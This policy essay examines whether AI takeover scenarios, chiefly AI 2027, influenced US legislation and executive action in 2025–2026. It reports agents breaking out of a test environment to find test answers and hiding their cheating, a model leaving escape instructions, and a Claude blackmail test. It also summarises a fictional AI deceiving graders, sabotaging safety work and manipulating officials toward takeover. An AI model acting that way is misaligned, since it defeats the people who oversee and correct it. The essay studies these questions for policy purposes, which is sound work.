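The closest match between "AI 2027" and later events concerned hacking. "AI 2027" said that the training that made an AI good at programming would also make it good at breaking into computers. Anthropic said much the same in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, and limited access to about 40 organisations. In the scenario, a company keeps a powerful model to itself in January 2027. The scenario also had the Defense Department contracting directly with the leading company in early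 2026, and Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025.

Other parallels are looser. In the story, the company sidelines or dismisses employees sympathetic to AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused certain military uses. Both involve a conflict over safety, but a reader looking for resemblances could find them in many plots. China is central to the scenario but had done little that matched it. The reviewer acknowledged he could not measure how many details had come true, and moved his estimate only from 2032 to 2031.

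Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), is a second test. He correctly predicted AI systems that write out their reasoning, training runs costing $100 million, and American controls on exports of AI chips, though he predicted the export controls for 2024 and they came in 2022. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split along political lines, but told Collier he had basically got both predictions wrong.

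This is a good record for such an ambitious exercise, but it covers only two scenarios with the same lead author. People remember the 2021 essay because it did well, and the record of all AI scenarios published that year might be worse.

### The arguments for each form

Max Harms's list of influential stories has the weaknesses of any list of successes, but he also gives reasons for expecting novels to persuade. They appear in *Red Heart is Now Available*, the essay that announced his thriller about AI in China.

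He argues that readers spend far longer with a thriller than with a technical paper, and notes that many laypeople who finished *AI 2027* would not have read half as much technical prose. The experiments reviewed by Rahmani and colleagues partly support him, since they suggest that the main advantage of stories is that people choose to watch them. But a novel has to find readers first, and Lunt's admiring review, *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, noted that *Red Heart* had only one review on the book website Goodreads.

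Harms thinks fiction also makes people less defensive, because they don't feel they have to argue with a character. The evidence is mixed. In Green and Brock's experiments, readers who were absorbed in a story found fewer false notes in it, but state legislators raised more objections to a story about one man than to a story about a community.

Harms says that detail makes a story feel true, and cites the conjunction fallacy. Experiments support this well, but they show people mistakenly judging a more detailed scenario to be more probable. Harms accepts that most of a novelist's advantages work equally well for falsehoods. He once confidently told an important stranger that Disney did not own Disney World, an idea he had picked up from a novel.

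A novelist can also assume that an AI wants power and help readers think through the consequences, but an official still has to ask whether real AI systems want power.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, give different reasons for making the scenario concrete. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they had found no good scenario that really worked through how events would unfold. Kokotajlo says that writing a full story exposes plot holes and sometimes shows that a dismissed possibility makes sense at every step. It also raises new questions, as in 2021, when he began to wonder how chatbots would talk about their own feelings only once his story reached that point.

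Kokotajlo may be right that imagining events in detail helps him, but it is doubtful that it improves judgement in general, because Tetlock's scenario exercises made experts less accurate. Kokotajlo treats scenarios as a complement to ordinary probability forecasts, which is the safer way to use them.

The best-supported claim is that concrete predictions let people find out later who was right. Reviewers checked *AI 2027* and could say which parts had failed. An adviser who repeats a date in a meeting looks foolish if the authors revise it, as Krishnan's reaction suggests, while enjoying a novel carries no such risk. But a novel that names no date gains little credibility when events start to resemble it, whereas *AI 2027* probably gained a good deal in 2026.

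There is good reason to think that taking part in an exercise affects people more than reading does, but there is little evidence about what officials do afterwards. To compare the formats fairly, researchers could give officials of similar rank the same AI takeover scenario as a chapter of a novel, a dated forecast or an afternoon's exercise, then count how many in each group asked their staff for a follow-up within a month.

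## AI takeover scenarios and real AI incidents in Washington, 2025–2026

Nobody has run that comparison, but events in Washington since April 2025 roughly test two of the four conditions, an elite reader and good timing. *AI 2027* came out a year before the first of two shocks. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company. The gap makes it possible to compare what officials did with only a story and what they did after real events.

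### 2025: a story without an incident

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* ten weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, who had direct access to the president, read it. He also discussed it in an interview.

Talk of losing control of AI soon became more common in Congress. On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI "must lead". According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said he was writing a bill on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI advocacy group, told members that the country was in two races, one with China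 for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for the risk that people would lose control of them.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected other members' reactions. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the risks of letting AI do AI research, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*. Transformer wrote that members' grasp of the subject would have been unthinkable a few months earlier, but also recalled a similar burst of interest in spring 2023, two years before the scenario was published.

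Some members may have had *AI 2027* in mind, but they named other sources. Besides the film, Krishnamoorthi cited a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* recounts that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about two pieces of research. In one, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. The other concerned "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally for months before turning harmful.

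The administration's main AI policy document of 2025, published in July, took a different position. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes its description of the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and its call to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Congress was also considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation around the time of the June hearing.

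Few legislators had said much about AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal survey, used AI models to collect and score public statements by every member of Congress. About 20 members, or 4 per cent, seemed to take AGI seriously, and several of them worried mainly about losing to China. The scoring was noisy, and politicians' statements may not reflect their beliefs or votes. But the group included Moran, the Democratic representative Ted Lieu and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who all took a leading part in the events of 2026.

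### Mythos and the June 2 order

Officials reacted to Mythos within weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a process in which companies would release AI systems only after the systems had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". He named Mythos as the first system to make this necessary. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials were talking much more about immediate threats to national security than about existential danger.

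Part of the response to Mythos predated it. The White House cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One person familiar with the plan told Axios that work on it had begun before Anthropic announced the model (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). Many of the ideas under discussion were in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

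Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives in attendance, but cancelled at the last minute. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credits Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross with reviving the order. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and invited companies to give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

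The cancelled version was only slightly stricter. CSIS compared the signed order with a leaked draft and found that the main difference was the early-access period, which was 90 days in the draft. Sharing was voluntary in both, although some people involved in the negotiations had wanted it to be compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. David Sacks, still an adviser after leaving his post as White House AI czar, argued successfully for the shorter period and a voluntary system. He also pushed for a sentence saying that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

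CSIS concluded that Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach, since most large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. Klare sees a shift toward caution and also cites a 6 June memorandum requiring rigorous testing of AI used for national security. Both have a point, because the government had promised in 2025 to get out of the industry's way and was now asking to examine products before release, though companies could still refuse.

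None of these accounts mentions *AI 2027* or any role for Vance in the order. The scenario had predicted that AI systems would become good at hacking, but after Anthropic announced a model that was, officials had reason to worry without the scenario. The order's tests also cover only hacking ability, not whether an AI would act against its developer's wishes.

### Hugging Face and the July bills

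On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and nobody had told them to break in, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems during testing.

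Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI model takes a dangerous action that its developer did not intend. Officials could order the developer to shut the model down, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Developers would also have to ensure that they could shut their models down.

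The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. All developers of the most advanced models would have to publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Larger developers would also have to undergo yearly independent audits and assess the risks of models they use only internally. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

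Most of the FRONTIER Act existed before the break-in, although the dates suggest that the break-in produced both bills. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that already contained the audits and transparency rules. Roll Call covered the draft the same day in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the July bill was a stand-alone measure drawn from that draft.

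Transformer had called the draft the most serious AI safety bill yet but expected it to fail, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were sceptical. Several AI safety groups also opposed it, mainly because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

Between June and July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the bill's block on state laws, cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and added the power to suspend a model. The Hugging Face break-in probably did more for the bill's publicity and support than for its text, because two days is very little time to write a new emergency power and get six sponsors to agree to it, and an aide to Trahan had said in early June that the final bill would be tougher. Trahan called the break-in a "preview of the catastrophic risk this technology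 can pose", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Obernolte gave more general reasons, such as the speed of AI progress and the need for clear rules, in a statement printed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Before OpenAI's disclosure, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Afterwards, he said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed.

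The origin of the Kill Switch Act is less clear. The bill's subject closely matches the incident, but Lieu and Moran may have drafted it beforehand. Moran had already asked about automated AI research a year earlier, and Lieu had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte. Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* dates the task force's report to December 2024. *AI 2027* appeared four months later, so it can't have started Lieu's or Obernolte's interest in AI policy.

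| Measure | Related shock | Did a version exist before the shock? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | Mythos | Partly: one testing plan was under way, and Biden's order had similar ideas | In force, but voluntary for companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Hugging Face | Yes, the draft of 4 June | Not passed |
| Warner's testing proposal | Hugging Face | Yes, Warner had already made the proposal | Not passed |
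| AI Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face | Unknown | Not passed |

Kingdon's theory predicts this pattern, in which scenarios are rarely a source of new measures. The AI Futures Project published its own proposals in *AI 2040* on 9 July, too late to have influenced the June draft.

### September: an accord and a hearing

Many people still treated the July incident as a cybersecurity issue in August, but by September they were talking about losing control of AI, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Companies kept disclosing new incidents, some involving government websites.

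Trump at first dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six companies, who promised internal controls and outside auditors. Like the June order, the accord did not need a vote in Congress. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor.

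The day after the accord, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified about the scenario's central idea, a future in which companies put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", with less and less direct human supervision. His testimony counts as reaching the third rung of the ladder of policy uptake, an official agenda.

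The Hugging Face break-in was the senators' main example, however, and they had not met to discuss a scenario. Chris Painter, the president of METR, provided much of the detail. He testified that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part and that some had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) identifies Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher and the head of the AI Futures Project but does not mention *AI 2027*. Hawley may have wanted him as much for his time at OpenAI as for *AI 2027*.

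Other people at the hearing proposed most of the remedies. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, suggested holding companies liable without proof of intent when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

Kokotajlo raised the prospect of AI building AI, which led senators to ask whether stricter rules would let China get ahead. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did, and the Democrat Gary Peters shared her worry. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Members of the House committee had heard much the same argument fifteen months earlier. Real incidents had made loss of control a respectable subject, but they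 had not settled what to do about competition with China.

### After the November elections

The administration continued with voluntary measures in October. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the end of January 2027). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that it would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The dangers that could justify blocking a model included its escape from the developer's control. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

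The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

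That figure is weak evidence of how many voters fear an AI takeover, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose for their effect on electricity bills and water supplies. Several of the winners whom Marwick (2026) describes in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* had campaigned mainly on data centres, although Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, had called for a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models. Daniel Schiff found that Congress follows public attention to AI's economic effects but not to its ethical ones, which suggests that data centres will get Congress's attention more easily than loss of control will.

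The July bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in a friendlier House, but Democrats have not agreed on how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected next speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose because it would take over part of their work. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. If every member voted, two-thirds would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

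### Whether an elite reader and good timing were enough

Vice President Vance read *AI 2027* within weeks of its publication, and legislators who later wrote bills were asking about its main themes that summer. Yet the administration's July 2025 plan took the opposite approach to regulation. Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* is a close parallel. In both cases, a story reached the top of government but had no visible effect on a policy the administration was already committed to.

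Trump, Wiles, Bessent and Sacks settled the terms of the June 2026 order, so Vance's opinion was not the one that mattered most that year. It is unclear from accounts of their negotiations whether any of the four had read an AI takeover scenario. The "elite reader" condition is too loose if any senior official satisfies it. A stricter version would require the reader to take part in the decision being explained.

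The scenario was well timed by the standard applied to the historical cases, because it came out soon after a change of administration, while the White House was preparing its main statement of AI policy. For a year, only statements, a hearing about China and a promise of a bill followed. Officials acted only after the shocks, which came 12 and 15 months after publication. Similarly, the events that helped *Red Alert* and *Rendezvous with Rama* came years after they were published.

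These cases suggest that a story can influence policy even if it appears before officials are ready to act, but only if it is remembered or has an advocate when they become ready. The AI Futures Project had an advantage over most novelists because its staff kept revising their forecasts and were available when a senator needed a witness, and Kokotajlo was doing part of a policy entrepreneur's work.

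The predictions drawn from Kingdon's theory allow two years for a story to have an effect. For *AI 2027* that period ends in April 2027, three months after the new Congress meets, so the result could still change.

### Two explanations for the events of 2026

One explanation is that the incidents moved policy and the scenarios mattered little. The dates support this. *AI 2027* was out for twelve months without a major incident, and nobody has traced a decision in Washington during that time to it, whereas Trump signed an order about two months after the Mythos announcement. Officials also cited the incidents as reasons. Hassett named Mythos, and Trahan and Warner cited the break-in. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked proposals from both parties to recent cyber incidents. Mythos would surely have alarmed bankers and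 security officials even if nobody had ever written a story about AI.

The other explanation is that scenarios had given officials terms, witnesses and expectations, which they used once an incident occurred. It fits the Hugging Face break-in better than it fits Mythos. Within days, many legislators saw the break-in as an early sign of AI escaping human control, though they could have seen it as an ordinary security failure by OpenAI or as a case for the courts. Bernie Sanders said it was "not science fiction", and the Kill Switch Act uses the phrase "loss-of-control scenario". Kingdon thought a focusing event needs ideas already in circulation, and such ideas were available in July 2026.

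Officials could have got the idea of loss of control from many sources besides scenarios. AI safety researchers had been writing about it for years before *AI 2027*, and Beall used the phrase in Congress in June 2025. Laboratory experiments, company executives and several decades of films had also spread the idea. Officials' different responses to the two shocks also have a simpler explanation. They spoke of hacking after Mythos because Anthropic had announced a model that was good at hacking, and of loss of control after Hugging Face because OpenAI's agents had done something nobody told them to do.

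The first explanation is better supported. The shocks explain when officials acted, and earlier proposals explain much of what they put forward. Scenarios may have helped a small group of legislators understand the July incident quickly and take it more seriously than they otherwise would have, but so far the only direct sign of this is Kokotajlo's appearance at a hearing the incident prompted.

### Evidence that could decide between them

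Drafts of the Kill Switch Act would be the most useful documents. If Lieu's staff first wrote "loss-of-control scenario" on 21 or 22 July, the incident probably prompted the bill. If the phrase was in a draft from the spring, the sponsors had been expecting such an incident, and it would be worth finding out why. Versions of the FRONTIER Act written between 4 June and 23 July would show when the power to suspend a model was added.

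An early draft of the bill would still not prove that anyone had used a scenario. Researchers would need a detail that appears in both *AI 2027* and the bill but not in earlier proposals. The FRONTIER Act's rules on models that companies use internally look like a promising candidate, because much of the danger in *AI 2027* grows inside a company before the public knows about it. But the June draft's transparency rules resembled existing laws in California and New York, so staff may well have started from those laws.

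Before mentioning any title, interviewers should ask congressional staff what they read while drafting. They should also talk to the people who negotiated the June order, including those who opposed it. They could then check the answers against emails, calendars and records of briefings by the AI Futures Project.

Researchers could run a larger test with hearing transcripts by counting how often members and witnesses cite scenarios, experiments and real incidents before and after 21 July 2026. They could then compare members who had cited a scenario or attended a briefing on one before that date with colleagues of the same party on the same committees who had not. If scenarios influenced how members responded, the first group should have described the break-in as a loss of control sooner and backed the bills more often. A difference would not be conclusive, since members who were already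 worried about AI are more likely to have read *AI 2027*. But if there were no difference, it would be hard to argue that the scenario had prepared anyone. This work could begin now because Congress publishes its transcripts, while the drafts and emails may not be released for years.

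## Whether AI takeover scenarios give a concrete mechanism and a usable remedy

In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told senators that companies wanted AI to take over the work of making AI, which is how *AI 2027* opens. A senator who believed him would still have needed to know how that leads to humans losing power and what Congress could do about it.

### The chain of events in *AI 2027*

The story begins with AI speeding up research at the invented company OpenBrain, where it raises the pace of progress on algorithms by half in early 2026. By March 2027 a new model codes better than any human, and 200,000 copies of it quadruple the pace. OpenBrain has also let this model reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. The lists hold more information, but people can't read them.

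Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that, during training, OpenBrain can reward honesty only where it can check the answers, and elsewhere rewards whatever looks honest. By September 2027 its best AI has learned to please its graders while pursuing its own aims, chiefly to continue its research and gain influence. Researchers find warning signs. For example, the AI does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been sabotaging the work. A committee of executives and officials reviews the evidence, which is circumstantial. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using the AI because China is only two months behind.

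The AI then designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor advises cabinet members, legislators and generals. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they give it increasing control of American weapons. A Chinese AI does the same in Beijing. The two AIs arrange a treaty that replaces both with a single AI serving their joint interests, and in 2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

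| Step | Date in the story | Could officials check it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | 2026–2027 | Largely, if companies share internal data |
| AI reasons in a form people can't read | March 2027 | Yes, but only by asking the company |
| AI acquires goals its developer did not intend | By September 2027 | Partly: misbehaviour is visible, but goals are not |
| AI designs a successor loyal to itself | November 2027 | No |
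| Senior officials come to depend on AI advice | From December 2027 | Yes, by recording their own use |
| Armed forces hand over weapons and production | 2028 | Yes, from contracts and budgets |
| AI kills people with biological weapons | 2030 | Partly: tests can measure its knowledge of biology |

Officials can check the early steps of a takeover scenario better than the later ones. METR has already used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company is progressing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 per cent.

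Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice bad goals much more easily and the story becomes more hopeful. A developer knows whether its AI reasons in English, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a questionnaire that outside evaluators sent to companies. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals, so the evaluators could ask about unreadable reasoning but not for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers.

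The hardest step to check is the central one, in which an AI acquires goals that nobody intended. Officials can see misbehaviour, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Fist and colleagues add that an OpenAI model reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's controls, though their contents are still unclear. But in *AI 2027*, a dangerous AI mostly behaves well to keep its developer's trust, so good behaviour is no reassurance. Officials were able to check *WarGames* within a week, but they can't test this part of *AI 2027* by waiting to see what happens.

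### From computer networks to armies

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that these scenarios become implausible when they reach the armed forces. To take power by force, AI would have to seize the military's weapons, build its own, or convince the military not to fight. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment as a company commander, and he writes that AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.

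The American armed forces have more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of the equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. Even the drones the military calls AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, run narrow software instead of general-purpose models, and need a crew to launch them. The military also changes slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. In an August report for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) lists eight bottlenecks to military use of AI, including bureaucracy, industrial limits and testing requirements.

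Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. He also expects that the time needed would let people become more alert to the danger. As with the blackout novel, a low chance for one route is little evidence about the others, but Steckler does better than most critics by considering three.

Other readers with practical knowledge object at the same point. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how humanity is killed. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a hardware engineer told Kokotajlo that his team needed someone with a couple of decades of experience making physical things.

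The scenario's robot production figures are doubtful. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting 10 per cent of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the "slowdown" ending, planners expect a million a month by the middle of 2028, a few months after the conversion begins. At the same output per factory, that would take the equivalent of every car factory in the country. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent managers and the robots themselves would speed up the work, but an engineer has no way to confirm this.

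An official's reaction may therefore depend on which expert he asks. A cybersecurity specialist in 2026 would probably call the early steps realistic, but a logistics officer would probably call the later ones unrealistic.

Steckler also predicts that security professionals will dismiss dramatic takeover stories, and that advocates would do better to warn about poorly controlled military AI. Such AI is already dangerous, and he thinks many of the same safeguards would help against both problems. Biddle (2026) makes a similar complaint about a technology industry absorbed in imaginary doomsdays in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. Steckler's prediction about the audience is plausible but has had little testing. Hill and Gerras (2024), writing for the Army War College, called the rise of "empowered" military AI inevitable and urged the country to prepare for it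 through measures including arms control. They were writing about armies that choose to give AI authority, which is easier for an officer to accept than a revolt by machines.

### Gaining control without a fight

The best reply to Steckler is that the AI in *AI 2027* relies on ordinary lobbying and never has to defeat an army. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but it decides against one because people might still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues maintain that the plot would still work if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the people it advises already want to beat China and believe the AI is safe. In their summary of the lessons, they say that humans give the AI autonomy voluntarily.

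On this account, helicopters that need human pilots offer less protection than Steckler suggests. A pilot follows orders from a general, who may be relying on an AI's assessment of the enemy, so people could operate every weapon and still lose control of the decisions about when to use them.

The dispute is then mostly about how quickly institutions would start relying on AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the view that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that deeper procurement commitments make it harder to ensure later that humans can keep pace with warfare. It cites news reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude in a raid in Venezuela and AI in its strikes on Iran. Those reports weaken one of Steckler's points, because general-purpose models can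 enter military operations well before anyone puts them in drones.

Using an AI to help plan an operation is very different from being unable to act without it, but officials can watch for a shift from one to the other. A defence department could record how often commanders overrule the AI's recommendations and run regular exercises with the system switched off. If performance without it collapses from one year to the next, the takeover scenario has become more credible.

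### Losing influence gradually

Some researchers think humans could lose control without any AI planning it. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each company or ministry that replaces staff may be acting sensibly. Voting and consumer choice can continue while having less and less influence.

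The race ending of *AI 2027* has a similar stage. In 2029, before the killing starts, leaders and managers still appear to do their jobs, but the AI makes the decisions.

A gradual account of AI takeover avoids Steckler's objection, since nobody has to capture an airfield, and it doesn't require an AI with secret goals. But it is weaker as a concrete mechanism, because experts have no decisive step to test and officials have no particular moment at which to intervene. Its advocates need an indicator, such as the share of national income that goes to human workers, more than they need a plot. They could use a steadily worsening figure as supporters of the bird flu laws used the count of human cases, but only if people on both sides accepted it as a measure of the danger. A fall in labour's share of income would first look like an economic problem, and officials would probably respond with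 economic policy.

### What the texts ask officials to do

The pseudonymous LessWrong commenter robo complained in *robo's Shortform* (2024) that almost none of the forum's posts on AI worked out what governments could do if 40 per cent of people came to fear a takeover. The answers in the main texts published since then differ widely.

*AI 2027* gives no remedy. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't endorse many of the choices even in the slowdown ending, though it describes in detail what officials do. A committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the private link between copies of the suspect AI, brings in several dozen outside researchers and eventually shuts the AI down. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him emergency powers over industry, to move most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing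 power from 20 to 50 per cent. The government also requires tracking devices in AI chips.

An official looking for instructions could easily treat these measures as advice, and some would be dangerous to copy. In that ending, for example, ten to twenty executives and officials end up in charge of a superintelligent AI, and people keep their freedom largely because this group behaves well. In the technical part of the ending, the company goes back to an AI that reasons in readable English, which is a more useful measure that a legislator could turn into a short rule.

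*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an international halt. It would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and ban publishing research on more powerful AI techniques. The book includes a story about an AI that escapes and destroys humanity, but their argument doesn't depend on the story's details. They argue that you can predict that a much better chess player will beat you without predicting the moves. In *The Problem*, a statement from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) cite Go, in which AI went from never beating top professionals to far surpassing them.

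Kaveh replies that the physical world is unlike a chessboard because moving materials takes time and secret preparations can be discovered. The chess argument may still be sound, but it gives no concrete mechanism, so an official would have to accept the outcome without a chain of steps to check.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is openly a recommendation. In its story, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and to verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies would disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make a trained model work, so that outsiders could check their work.

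Yudkowsky and Soares would ban the publication of AI research because they fear that published methods would help someone build superintelligence in secret. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require publication. The group fears secrecy because in *AI 2027* a handful of people make the crucial decisions before the public knows what the AI can do. Security officials would also object to Plan A, since it would give Chinese researchers the methods that American companies now try to protect.

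### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny. In this test, the proposer writes a detailed, plausible scenario in which the policy succeeds. If that proves hard, the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or has side effects that its supporters had not admitted. The test includes a check on incentives, and the project's staff told a reader that it counts against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves very differently from what its interests would suggest.

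The method can also test a small proposal, such as the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days in July. In a story where the act was already law, Homeland Security could have ordered a shutdown on the first day, but only if it had known about the incident. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department. A company could comply and still report three days after the agents had finished, to a department without the power to shut them down. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would leave about a day to act. Writing the story shows that the shutdown power is of little use without much faster reporting.

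But Tversky and Kahneman warned that a detailed story of success can also make a planner overconfident. A planner can guard against this by writing several stories in which the policy fails. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* instead offers policymakers five futures, from a collapse of interest in AI to explosive growth in its abilities, to help them look for policies that would work in all five.

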